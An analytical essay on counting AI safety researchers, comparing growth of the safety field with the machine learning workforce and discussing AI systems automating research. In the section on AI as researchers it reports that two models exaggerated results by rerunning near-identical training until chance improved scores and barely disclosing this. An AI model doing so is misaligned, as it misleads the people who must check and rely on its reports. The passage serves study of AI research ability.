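OpenAI was advertising four sales roles for every research role, and Anthropic was advertising between two and three. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips made up 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, roughly 50 of them in research. Those 50 would include capabilities research as well as safety. Safety jobs in engineering or policy would probably be listed in other categories, so the number of safety openings could exceed 50.

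Denain and Hutcheson warn that job postings show which jobs a company is trying to fill, not who already works there. A team with 20 openings might be large and growing, or might not exist yet. One ad for a research engineer could lead to ten hires or none.

The same caution applies to the age of a posting. *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page by FirstIn, which sells job alerts, listed 749 openings at OpenAI on 21 August 2026. The oldest, for a researcher in "Robustness & Safety Training", had been open for 3.2 years, and one for an alignment researcher had been open for two years. FirstIn suggests that when a job stays open for months, the standard is high, the pay is wrong or nobody is accepting. But OpenAI may keep one advertisement open and hire from it repeatedly. The ten oldest postings also included ones for a data engineer and several software engineers, so long-running advertisements were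 not limited to safety jobs.

### All employees or research staff only

How much sales hiring affects the safety share depends on the denominator. Take an invented company with 2,000 employees, of whom 400 are research staff and 60 of those work on safety. Safety researchers are 3% of all employees but 15% of research staff. The two shares are related by

safety ÷ all employees = (safety ÷ research staff) × (research staff ÷ all employees)

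which in this case is 15% × 20% = 3%. Suppose the company now hires 1,000 more people. The middle column of the table shows what happens if they all work in sales. In the last column, 12% of them are researchers, as in Anthropic's advertisements, and the company assigns 15% of those new researchers to safety.

| | At the start | 1,000 sales hires | 1,000 mixed hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
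| Research staff | 400 | 400 | 520 |
| Safety researchers | 60 | 60 | 78 |
| Safety as a share of all employees | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Safety as a share of research staff | 15% | 15% | 15% |

In the middle column, safety researchers' share of all employees falls by a third although the research department is unchanged. In the last column, the share also falls, even though the company has hired 18 more safety researchers and divides its research effort as before. A journalist could accurately report that the safety share had dropped at either company.

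The safety share of all employees can also stay the same when the makeup of the research staff changes. If the original company replaced 200 salespeople with 200 capabilities researchers, safety researchers would still be 3% of its 2,000 employees, but their share of research staff would fall from 15% to 10%. The share of research staff matters more to anyone worried that capabilities research is outpacing safety research, and a figure like Olson's would not show that it had fallen.

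Research staff are therefore the better denominator for judging how a company divides its technical effort. The share of all employees is more relevant to the company's overall priorities, including how much it spends on selling its models.

Olson's figure can't be converted directly from a share of all employees to a share of research staff. If 20% of the four companies' employees worked in research, 373 safety researchers would make up about 17% of research staff, and if 40% did, about 8.5%. Both results assume that all 373 do research. If the count includes trust and safety or policy staff, they would have to be subtracted from the 373 first, and nobody has published how many there are.

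### Safety work outside the safety teams

AI companies can reasonably object that all of these counts leave out much of their safety work, because it happens outside the teams with "safety" in their names. An engineer on a training team may spend one day making a model better at spreadsheets and the next teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Product engineers build filters and monitoring systems, and security staff try to stop people from stealing the models.

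Companies have good reasons to put safety researchers on the teams that train models. The people training a model can correct a fault themselves, whereas a separate safety team may only be able to report it and hope that someone acts. A company that does this could make its models safer while appearing to have fewer safety staff.

Kokotajlo, by then a critic of OpenAI, told Goldman that some members of the company's dissolved superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. A count that assumed all the team's members had stopped doing safety work would therefore have been too low.

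The undercount could be large because the rest of the company is so much bigger than the safety team. If OpenAI had 200 safety staff among 4,500 employees, the other 4,300 would need to spend only about 5% of their time on safety, or two hours a week, to add another 200 full-time equivalents. Most of them presumably do no safety work, since many work in sales or administration, but 1,000 engineers who each spent one day a week on safety would also add 200.

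Outsiders have almost no way to check such a claim. Members of a named team often appear as authors on its papers, and McAleese used author lists to estimate how many members there were. But nobody publishes how many hours product engineers spend on safety. The engineers may not know either, because some work improves both safety and the product.

After OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team and reassigned its seven members, Intelligibberish presented the decision as a sign that the company was neglecting safety. OpenAI could equally present it as spreading the team's expertise through the company. Deciding between these interpretations would require knowing what the seven people did in their new jobs, which a staff count doesn't show.

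Even specialists who assess the companies depend heavily on what the companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic AI risks, asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies for its AI Safety Index of July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers relied largely on public policies, published research, news reports and company disclosures, supplemented by a survey. Four of the companies, including xAI, did not answer the survey, and companies that don't respond to a voluntary survey are unlikely to disclose how their employees divide their time.

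Published research is another place to look for safety work, because it can include papers by people outside the safety teams. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* measured the share of each company's published research that concerned safety. Its author thought the measurement was accurate but doubted that it was closely related to the quantity of interest.

Comments on the post explain some of the problems. The companies don't publish most of their work on making language models more capable, so safety makes up a larger share of their publications than of their research. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of research in the natural sciences, which lowers its safety share compared with companies that mostly study language models. The analysis also missed many of Anthropic's safety publications, and the author planned to add them in a second version.

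Job advertisements may be more useful for following one company over time. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings from Anthropic and OpenAI, which was up to date in late November 2026. A researcher could apply one definition of a safety job to every month in the archive, and count jobs on training and product teams if their descriptions mention safety. This would show what work the companies advertised, but not how many people they hired or what those people did.

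The companies could settle much of the question by publishing an annual count of their safety staff in full-time equivalents, with a fixed definition and an independent check. A count that includes the one day a week a product engineer spends on safety should also exclude the day a safety team member spends making the product more useful.

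## Whether the safety share rose

The claim that AI safety researchers have become a larger share of the machine learning workforce rests on four premises:

1. The early count of safety researchers is right.
2. The late count is right.
3. Both counts use the same definition.
4. The chosen workforce grew more slowly than the number of safety researchers.

If all four are true, the share rose. The first two are slightly stronger than the argument requires, because errors matter only if they differ in proportion between the two dates, but errors in estimates this informal usually do differ in that way.

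### The early count

Nobody counted safety researchers in 2015, so the growth rate since then depends on which guess one accepts. With 604 technical researchers in 2025, yearly growth is

growth = (604 / number in 2015)^(1/10) − 1

| Technical safety researchers in 2015 | Increase by 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20-fold | 35% |
| 50 | 12-fold | 28% |
| 100 | 6-fold | 20% |

Whether the safety share rose can depend on how many safety researchers there were at the start. With workforce growth of 25% a year, the share rose if the starting count was 30 or 50 and fell if it was 100.

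The figure of 100 is the hardest to defend, because the back-cast in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives only 56, and McAleese agreed that even this was too high. The figure of 30 is one participant's recollection of how many people worked on existential risk, whereas the 604 include specialists in jailbreaks and robustness whom that participant might not have counted. A 2015 figure that used the 2025 definition would probably be somewhat above 30, so growth of roughly 30% a year is a reasonable estimate for the decade.

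In the same back-cast, the field's growth rate rose from about 22% a year between 2015 and 2020 to 31% a year between 2020 and 2025.

McAleese also fitted exponential curves to the back-casts. The curve in the 2022 post rose by 28% a year and the one in the 2025 post by 21%. Despite the lower growth rate, McAleese counted 604 researchers in 2025, more than the 484 given by extending the 2022 curve to that year.

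The fitted rate fell mainly because McAleese replaced a back-casting rule that makes growth look too fast with one that makes it look too slow. Separately, the old forecast was low because, according to McAleese, the 2022 curve passed through about 200 researchers in that year, well below the 277 in the count. Growth of 28% a year from 277 would have produced 581 by 2025, close to what McAleese found.

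### The 2025 count

McAleese probably missed people at universities and frontier companies, so the true number for 2025 may be well above 604. If it was 900, annual growth would be 34% instead of 28% from the 2015 count of 50, and 48% instead of 30% from the 2022 count of 277. The second rate changes more because the period is shorter. But the 2022 count probably missed academics too, so correcting only the 2025 count would exaggerate growth since 2022.

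Conference papers suggest that the lists may miss more people now than they used to. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified papers accepted at mainstream AI conferences and three ethics venues, and found 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. That is a 38-fold increase, while McAleese's retrospective estimate of staff at safety organisations rose about fourfold over the same years. The listed researchers are unlikely to have become nearly ten times as productive, so many of the newer papers must come from people outside the listed groups.

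Those people are not necessarily AI safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller found that most authors in safety and ethics had only one such paper. Some of the increase may also come from authors who now use the word "safety" for work they would once have called something else. But if even a small fraction of the new authors work mainly on safety, the field has grown faster than the organisational counts indicate.

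### One definition at both dates

The best pair of counts is McAleese's 277 for 2022 and 604 for 2025, which gives growth of 30% a year. McAleese used similar definitions for both, but the two lists do not cover the same groups.

| Group | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with their own row in 2022 | 197 | 223 |
| Groups that started in 2023 or later | None | 238 |
| Older groups and individuals with no row in 2022 | Not listed | 143 |
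| "Other": independent researchers, trainees and others | 80 | No row |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

The 2025 list dates one small Prague group to 2023, but the group was already listed in 2022, so the table includes it with the older groups.

The groups on the 2022 list grew by only 13% in three years, or about 4% a year. Anthropic grew from 15 researchers to 40 and Apart Research from 4 to 30, but McAleese listed three of the groups as closed and lowered the estimate for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI from 25 to 10. Nearly all the growth in the total therefore came from new groups and older ones that McAleese had not listed before.

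The new groups largely represent real growth, but the 143 people in older groups mostly reflect the 2025 list's wider coverage. Leaving them out of the 2025 figure lowers growth to 19% a year. The 2025 list also lacks the "Other" row, which had 80 people in 2022, and leaving out only those 80 raises growth to 45%. Making both corrections gives 33%. Because the two differences roughly cancel, 30% is a better estimate than the mismatched lists would suggest, although anything from about 20% to 40% is plausible.

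Including non-technical staff would raise the growth rate to 45% a year, but much of the non-technical increase also comes from a longer list.

An earlier pair of estimates shows how large such an effect can be. *State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs, up from fewer than 100 in the 2021 report. If both estimates are taken literally, the number more than tripled in a year. McAleese found only 55 at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in 2022, and fewer than 300 in the entire technical field. Benaich and Hogarth must have used a much broader definition than McAleese, and they may also have changed their definition between reports.

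Papers are easier to classify by one rule across several years, and the share of papers on safety rose, though the size of the increase depends on the rule. *Whose Safety?* found that safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, a 13-fold increase. *Brainrot* (2026), which examined leading machine learning and language-processing venues, put safety at about 9% of papers in 2022 and 12% in 2025, an increase of a third. *Brainrot* covers fewer years, but its much higher starting figure shows that it also counted many papers that *Whose Safety?* would have left out.

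In the wider literature, safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, to just over four times its original size, according to ETO. AI research as a whole more than doubled over those years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, so safety's share of it at most roughly doubled. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported an especially large jump in safety research in 2023. These sources give widely different estimates of how much safety's share of papers rose, but none suggests that it fell.

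### Growth of the workforce

Few measures of the machine learning workforce cover the same years as a usable safety count. Because the early safety counts are weak, it also helps to ask how many safety researchers there would need to have been at the start for the share to stay level. This break-even number is

break-even number = later safety count / growth multiple of the workforce

If the real starting number was lower than this, the share rose.

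**Conference attendance.** NeurIPS expected 13,500 people in 2019, according to AI Index (2019). Stanford HAI gives 26,380 for 2025, which is 1.95 times as many, or growth of about 12% a year. Safety researchers' share relative to attendance would have stayed the same if there had been about 310 of them in 2019 (604 divided by 1.95). Estimates from around that time were far lower, at 50 for 2020 and under 100 for 2021, so the share rose unless those estimates were too low by a factor of three or more. But places at popular conferences are limited, so attendance probably grew more slowly than the workforce.

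The years in between are unusable because most conferences moved online. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* found that attendance at nine of them almost doubled in 2020, which would make the safety share appear to nearly halve in a year.

Element AI's count of authors at 21 leading AI conferences, reported by VentureBeat, grew by about 11% a year from 2015 to 2018. McAleese's two rules for estimating past numbers of safety researchers both give growth of about 34% a year over the same period, from 22 people to 54 under one rule and from 56 to 134 under the other. Safety researchers' share almost certainly rose in those years, when a few new groups were enough to double the field.

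**Authors on arXiv.** The best recent data come from *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which counted about 155,600 people who posted a computer science paper to arXiv in 2021 and 308,600 in 2025, an increase of 19% a year. Measured against these totals, the safety share rose if there were fewer than about 305 safety researchers in 2021. McAleese counted 277 in 2022, and the 2025 back-cast gives 264 for 2021, even though it counts Anthropic, then in its first year, at its 2025 size. Both figures are below 305, so the share probably rose, but the margin is small.

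However, computer science is broader than AI. From 2010–2012 to 2023–2025, the number of authors in eight AI-related categories grew 9% to 10% a year relative to computer science as a whole. If that continued after 2021, the number of AI authors grew about 30% a year, and the break-even number drops to about 210. The 2021 figure could easily have been above or below that.

Li and colleagues also give two much more extreme results. The number of people submitting papers to the ICLR conference rose 25-fold between 2017 and 2025, or about 50% a year. By this measure the share fell, because it would have stayed level only if there had been 24 safety researchers in 2017, and even Todd's low estimate was 30. But ICLR was a young conference in 2017, and many of its later authors were already doing machine learning then but submitting their papers elsewhere. By contrast, the number of authors in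 DBLP, a database of formally published computer science papers, grew by only about 7% a year from 2010 to 2023.

The number of new US doctorates that NCSES classifies as artificial intelligence rose by 21% a year over the latest three years, but that is growth in the number of graduates each year, not in the size of the workforce. Nobody publishes a comparable count for AI safety.

Job advertisements have the same problem. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita found 331,445 US advertisements for AI developers in 2025, about a fifth of all those since 2010. That proportion would imply growth of about 26% a year if the rate had been constant, but advertisements fell in 2023, and their report gives no yearly counts to compare with a safety count.

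From 2022 to 2025, the number of safety researchers at the three companies in both of McAleese's technical lists fell from 20 to 15 at OpenAI, but rose from 20 to 30 at DeepMind and from 15 to 40 at Anthropic. Their total grew from 55 to 85, or 16% a year. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, OpenAI's total staff grew tenfold from 2021 to March 2025, while Anthropic's and DeepMind's more than tripled.

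The companies' staff figures start a year earlier than the safety counts, but this is unlikely to change the result. If staff had only tripled over four years at a steady rate, the companies would have needed about 125 safety researchers in 2025 to keep the share constant. Commenters thought McAleese's counts of safety researchers at companies were too low, so the real number may have been close to 125. However, OpenAI's staff grew tenfold, which raises the number needed further.

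The table lists these comparisons. Where the first year has no count, the safety growth rate comes from the 2025 back-cast and is probably too low.

| Workforce measure | Years | Workforce growth a year | Safety growth a year | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in DBLP | 2010–2023 | 7% | 20% | Rose |
| Authors at 21 AI conferences | 2015–2018 | 11% | 34% | Rose |
| NeurIPS attendance | 2019–2025 | 12% | 29% | Rose |
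| Computer science authors on arXiv | 2021–2025 | 19% | 23% | Probably rose |
| AI authors on arXiv | 2021–2025 | About 30%, extrapolated | 23% | Cannot be judged |
| New US doctorates in AI | Latest three years | 21% | No count | Cannot be judged |
| US advertisements for AI developers | 2010–2025 | About 26%, if steady | No matching series | Cannot be judged |
| Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 2021–2025; safety from 2022 | Over 32% | 16% | Probably fell |
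| Authors submitting to ICLR | 2017–2025 | 50% | 24% to 46% | Fell |

Safety researchers' share rose among researchers broadly but probably fell within the companies that build the most capable models. Most people want to compare safety researchers with the people who advance AI capabilities, but no one has counted the second group at two different times using the same method.

### The case that the share fell

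A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought that safety research was growing more slowly than capabilities research. McAleese had fitted a growth rate of 21% a year for technical safety researchers, and the commenter estimated that the capabilities field was growing by "more like 30-40%". The commenter cited a passage in which 80,000 Hours gives the company figures above and reports that new companies have entered the field and that the number of machine learning papers has roughly doubled every two years.

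This is a serious argument. OpenAI's staff grew by nearly 80% a year, and doubling every two years means growth of 41% a year, so 30% to 40% is a cautious estimate. These companies also train the most capable models, so someone worried about those models has good reason to care more about OpenAI's growth than about the number of people who post computer science papers. If capabilities research grows by 35% a year and safety research by 21%, the safety share falls by about 10% a year and halves in a little over six years.

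The 21% growth rate, which comes from the 2025 back-cast, is the weakest part of the comparison. McAleese's two direct counts give a rate of 30%. At that rate, the safety share would stay level if capabilities research also grew by 30% a year, and would fall by 7% a year if capabilities research grew by 40%.

OpenAI's growth is also a poor guide to the growth of the field. A researcher who moves there from a university or a competitor adds to its headcount without adding to the number of people in AI. Many of its new employees also sell products. DeepMind's growth probably includes researchers who were already working on AI at Google Brain before the two merged in 2023. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to separate people who are "truly advancing capabilities" from those who sell the product or do other machine learning research.

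80,000 Hours took its figure for papers from work that Mario Krenn and colleagues published in 2022, so the figure doesn't cover the years since. It fits AI papers on arXiv, which rose from 5,478 in 2015 to 34,736 in 2020 according to AI Index, or 45% a year. But other collections grew much more slowly. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, which is 26% a year, though one of the five did not meet in 2014. Stanford HAI found about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, or 9% a year. *Position* (2025), a paper on the strain that this growth puts on conferences, projected from the past decade's trend that AI conference papers would triple between 2024 and 2030, which is about 20% a year.

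A more basic reply is that more papers may not mean more researchers, since each researcher may be writing more. Li and colleagues tested this by dividing credit for each paper equally among its authors, so that the number of papers equals the number of authors multiplied by average output per author. They then calculated how much of the growth came from each. From 2022 to 2025, after ChatGPT had made writing faster, about 99% of the growth in computer science papers on arXiv came from an increase in authors. When they credited only the first author of each paper, the figure was 91%.

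This result favours the commenter, but arXiv authors are not the same group as the workforce. About three quarters of the people who first posted a computer science paper there between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so much of the growth came from existing researchers who started to use the site. From 2010 to 2023, computer science papers on arXiv increased about 12-fold, while formal publications in DBLP only doubled. It has also become easier to be listed as an author, with the average paper having 2.6 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.8 in 2023–2025. More than half of the people who were authors in 2021 posted nothing in 2025.

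The commenter is therefore probably right about the frontier companies, where total headcount has grown faster than the safety teams by any plausible estimate. For machine learning as a whole, 30% to 40% is near the top of the estimates, and most of the broader measures suggest that the safety share rose.

### The absolute gap

Even where the share rose, the gap in numbers between safety researchers and other researchers grew much larger. The table compares McAleese's count of technical safety researchers, using the back-cast for 2021, with Li and colleagues' count of authors.

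| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers | 264 | 604 |
| Computer science authors on arXiv | 155,620 | 308,583 |
| Safety researchers as a percentage of authors | 0.17% | 0.20% |
| Difference | 155,356 | 307,979 |

The safety share rose by about 15% in relative terms. But the number of safety researchers grew by 340 while the number of authors grew by about 153,000, so the gap between them almost doubled. People can cite the share to argue that safety is catching up, or the gap to argue that it is falling further behind.

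The gap in headcount between the machine learning workforce and the safety field narrows only in a year when the safety field gains more people than the workforce does. In 2025 there were about 511 authors for every safety researcher, so if the number of authors keeps growing by 19% a year, the number of safety researchers would have to increase almost a hundredfold in one year to narrow the gap. If the number of safety researchers grew by 30% a year, the gap would keep widening for decades, even though the safety share would double about every eight years. So a widening gap is not evidence that the safety share has fallen.

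## What a change in the share would and would not show

People usually quote the safety share to support a further claim, for example that one more safety researcher would add a lot, that the field has too few people, or that safety gets too little of the world's research effort. Even an exact figure would support these claims only with extra assumptions, some of them doubtful.

### What one more researcher adds

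If returns are logarithmic, as the usual argument from neglectedness assumes, the value of one more safety researcher is proportional to 1/S, where S is the number already in the field. That value doesn't depend on how many people are building AI. If the machine learning workforce tripled while S stayed the same, the safety share would fall by two thirds, but an extra safety researcher would add as much as before.

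The share can also stay nearly flat while the field becomes much less neglected. The ratio of technical safety researchers to computer science authors on arXiv barely changed between 2021 and 2025, but the number of safety researchers more than doubled. If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more researcher therefore fell by 56%.

The logarithm is an assumption, and McAleese's 2022 post gives a reason to doubt it. McAleese ties the value of extra work to neglectedness, but also argues that a field's output doubles when its number of researchers doubles. If progress grew in the same way, the thousandth researcher would add as much as the tenth, and neglectedness would not matter. The two claims are compatible only if output and progress differ, for instance because the first researchers in a field take the easiest problems. McAleese does warn that more posts need not mean faster progress.

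The number of people building AI matters more if safety research has to be finished before dangerous systems arrive. Suppose the safety problem needs W researcher-years of work, and dangerous systems are K researcher-years of capabilities work away. With C capabilities researchers, those systems arrive in K/C years, and by then S safety researchers have done S × K/C researcher-years of work. They finish in time if

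S / C ≥ W / K

If W is 10,000 and K is 100,000, safety needs at least one researcher for every ten in capabilities. This ratio is the same whether there are 1,000 capabilities researchers or 10,000, because the larger group reaches dangerous systems ten times as fast and so 1,000 safety researchers are needed instead of 100. In this model, a falling ratio is bad news even if the number of safety researchers is rising.

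A low ratio doesn't show that one more safety researcher would add a lot. W is unknown and could plausibly lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. If it is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range, the chance of finishing safety research in time rises by a fixed amount each time S doubles and falls by the same amount each time C doubles. That chance therefore depends on the ratio of S to C, but the value of one more safety researcher is proportional to 1/S and doesn't depend on C.

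In the model, capabilities progress depends only on headcount, although computing power also drives it. The model also leaves out work that contributes to both safety and capabilities, and it doesn't specify how large W is relative to K. One reader told Aschenbrenner that the two kinds of research are fundamentally asymmetric, because a capabilities researcher may need only one way to improve a system, while alignment researchers have to find all the ways it could go wrong. If so, W could be large, and safety might require a far higher ratio than anyone has estimated.

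### How many people would be enough

Some problems need only a small field, so a small share does not by itself mean that the field has too few people. A reader of McAleese's 2025 count compared its 1,100 people with 690,900 full-time equivalents in green jobs in the UK and 16.2 million renewable energy jobs worldwide. Many of those jobs involve installing or running equipment, so they are a poor guide to how many researchers a technical problem needs.

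McAleese replied that almost any comparison is possible, since the Apollo programme took about 400,000 full-time equivalents and the law of universal gravitation took one person, Isaac Newton. McAleese thought the best comparisons were fairly recent technical projects with a specific goal, used ChatGPT with web search to estimate the size of several, and concluded that "a few thousand talented and focused people" can make progress on a major technical problem. These examples show that a few thousand people are sometimes enough, but not how often groups of that size fail.

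A safety field of 3,000 people would be less than 0.5% of the AI authors and inventors in Zeki's data, but more than 30% of the frontier researchers in Todd's estimate. If McAleese is right, safety could have all the people it needs and still be a tiny share of the machine learning workforce.

The field may already have a few thousand people by 80,000 Hours' broader definition. But McAleese's examples had a specific goal, while the technical safety researchers in the 2025 count work on everything from interpretability to jailbreaks. If the goal is to align superintelligent AI, Nguyen and peterbarnett would say that almost none of these researchers are working on it directly.

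Researchers' reports of what limits their work are better evidence of a shortage than the share is. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, and that exciting directions far outnumber the people available to pursue them. Researchers in most fields could probably say the same, but if the claim is true, new people would at least have useful work to do.

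Another reader replied to McAleese that a few thousand might be enough, but that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. The reader also thought the field could be spending its existing resources much faster. The asymmetry between too few and too many is a strong argument for growth even if McAleese's estimate is the most likely one. Suppose being one researcher short is nine times as bad as having one too many. The best size for the field is then the number that would be sufficient with 90% probability, which could be several times the most likely requirement. The argument assumes that surplus researchers are merely wasted, but some might speed up capabilities. It also applies equally well whatever the safety share is.

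Another objection to comparisons with the whole of machine learning is that most research in the field does not lead towards general AI. Someone who trains a model to predict crop yields isn't bringing dangerous systems closer and doesn't belong in C. This is true of most applied work, but it can be hard to tell in advance which research will lead towards general AI. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind current language models, in a 2017 paper that tested it mainly on translation. Narrowing the comparison also doesn't change how much safety work remains.

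### Differences between researchers

A headcount gives every researcher the same weight, although some produce far more than others. McAleese described the differences with Lotka's law, a formula for how many researchers in a field publish a given number of articles:

Y = C / X^n

Here Y is the number of researchers who have published X articles, C is now the number who have published one, and n is usually about 2. For six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, McAleese used C = 80 and found the best fit at n = 2.3. That gives 80 people with one post, about 16 with two (32 posts in total) and about 6 with three (18 posts). If the curve stops at ten posts, people with three or more are 14% of the authors but write 38% of the posts.

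McAleese found that doubling C, which doubles the number of people at every level of output, also doubles the total number of posts. This assumes that newcomers include the same proportion of prolific authors as the existing field. If a field grows mainly by taking on beginners, its output will grow more slowly than its headcount, at least until the beginners gain experience.

Even if some researchers produce much more than others, safety's share of output equals its share of researchers as long as output is distributed the same way among safety and capabilities researchers. The two shares differ only if the average researcher in one group produces more, and the likely reasons for that include differences in experience and computing power.

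Safety researchers are often new to the subject. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* compared AI agents with 28 "experienced researchers" who had worked on technical safety for an average of 2.5 years. If McAleese's two counts were complete, at least 54% of the technical researchers in 2025 had joined in the previous three years, but the true figure is probably lower because the first count missed some people. Many of these newcomers had presumably worked in other parts of machine learning.

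Access to computing power may matter more. Another of Aschenbrenner's readers pointed out that it is hard to work directly on alignment without being able to train models close to the cutting edge, which leaves most outsiders with toy models or theory. Suppose, for illustration, that a group's output is proportional to the square root of the product of its number of researchers and its computing power. A safety team with 10% of a company's researchers and 2% of its computing power would then produce about 4.5% as much as the whole company, less than half its share of the researchers.

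### AI systems as researchers

By late 2026 AI systems were doing part of both safety and capabilities research, and no published count of researchers included them. The most detailed evidence on capabilities comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

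The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica reports a pace 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the estimate. Even so, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the report as showing that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

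*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's figures imply that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. The paper stresses that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power, so extra labour normally brings diminishing returns. If progress rose with the square root of research labour, for example, a company would need about 2.9 times as much labour to go 1.7 times as fast. A count of Anthropic's staff would then miss an effect equivalent to nearly tripling its researchers.

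AI systems do much worse when they have to carry out a whole research project alone. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. Fable 5 did not improve on the starting point. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much it slowed training. The model seems to have achieved this by copying older methods.

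Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and barely mentioned this in their write-ups. Owen and Bye concluded that a human would have to check all of the models' research carefully, which reduces the labour the models save. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique in training still didn't fully match it, so carrying out a known idea was difficult, as was finding a new one.

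Other tests gave similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents make progress on research tasks when success is easy to verify, but not yet on open-ended ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. These results don't contradict METR, which measured the pace of a company where people and AI work together. For now, AI seems to help capabilities researchers much more than it replaces them.

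Headcount may not be a useful measure of capabilities research for long. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, and Lifland and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the best people in the world. After that, the number of people working on capabilities would be almost no guide to how much capabilities research was being done.

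Safety researchers have begun to automate their work too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. This task stands in for the problem of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Results were scored on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. After another five days, the agents reached 0.97.

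The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, equal to 20 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week, and cost about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics problems and partly on coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score and says that most alignment problems are less tidy.

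In August 2026 Chen and colleagues reported a broader test on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. The 28 human researchers proposed methods for seven of them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results.

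The comparison gives the agents an advantage. The humans had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals closed only 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

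In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, to 65%, close to the 72% that the released model reached after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI can do work that would otherwise take a safety team, although both scores come from an automated audit that may miss rare or subtle faults.

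The effect on the balance between safety and capabilities depends on which side gains more. If AI multiplies the output of the average safety researcher by u_S and that of the average capabilities researcher by u_C, then

effective ratio = (S × u_S) / (C × u_C)

Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers. If AI makes the safety researchers 1.5 times as productive and the capabilities researchers three times as productive, the effective ratio of safety to capabilities researchers falls from 10% to 5%, although nobody has changed jobs. If the multipliers were swapped, the ratio would rise to 20%. Changes this large exceed most of the changes in the safety share that anyone has tried to detect by counting people.

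No one has published comparable values of u_S and u_C, but there are reasons to expect capabilities to gain more. Anthropic says that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves problems whose solutions are hard to verify, and agents do worst on those problems. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes feedback harder to get. In their study, by contrast, many of the failures that the agents fixed already had public benchmarks.

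### What could be counted instead

Computing power is probably the most useful thing to count alongside people. Human researchers and AI agents both need it to run experiments, and companies already know how much they use. A company could publish the share of its research computing that goes to safety. This figure would include the agents' work, but it would leave out theorists who hardly use computers, and the company would have to decide how to classify work that serves both safety and other purposes.

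Another possibility is to measure how much of the research AI does. Epoch AI has divided the work of a frontier company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and used its own judgement to rate how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings would show any trend, and separate task lists for safety and capabilities research would show whether one was being automated faster.

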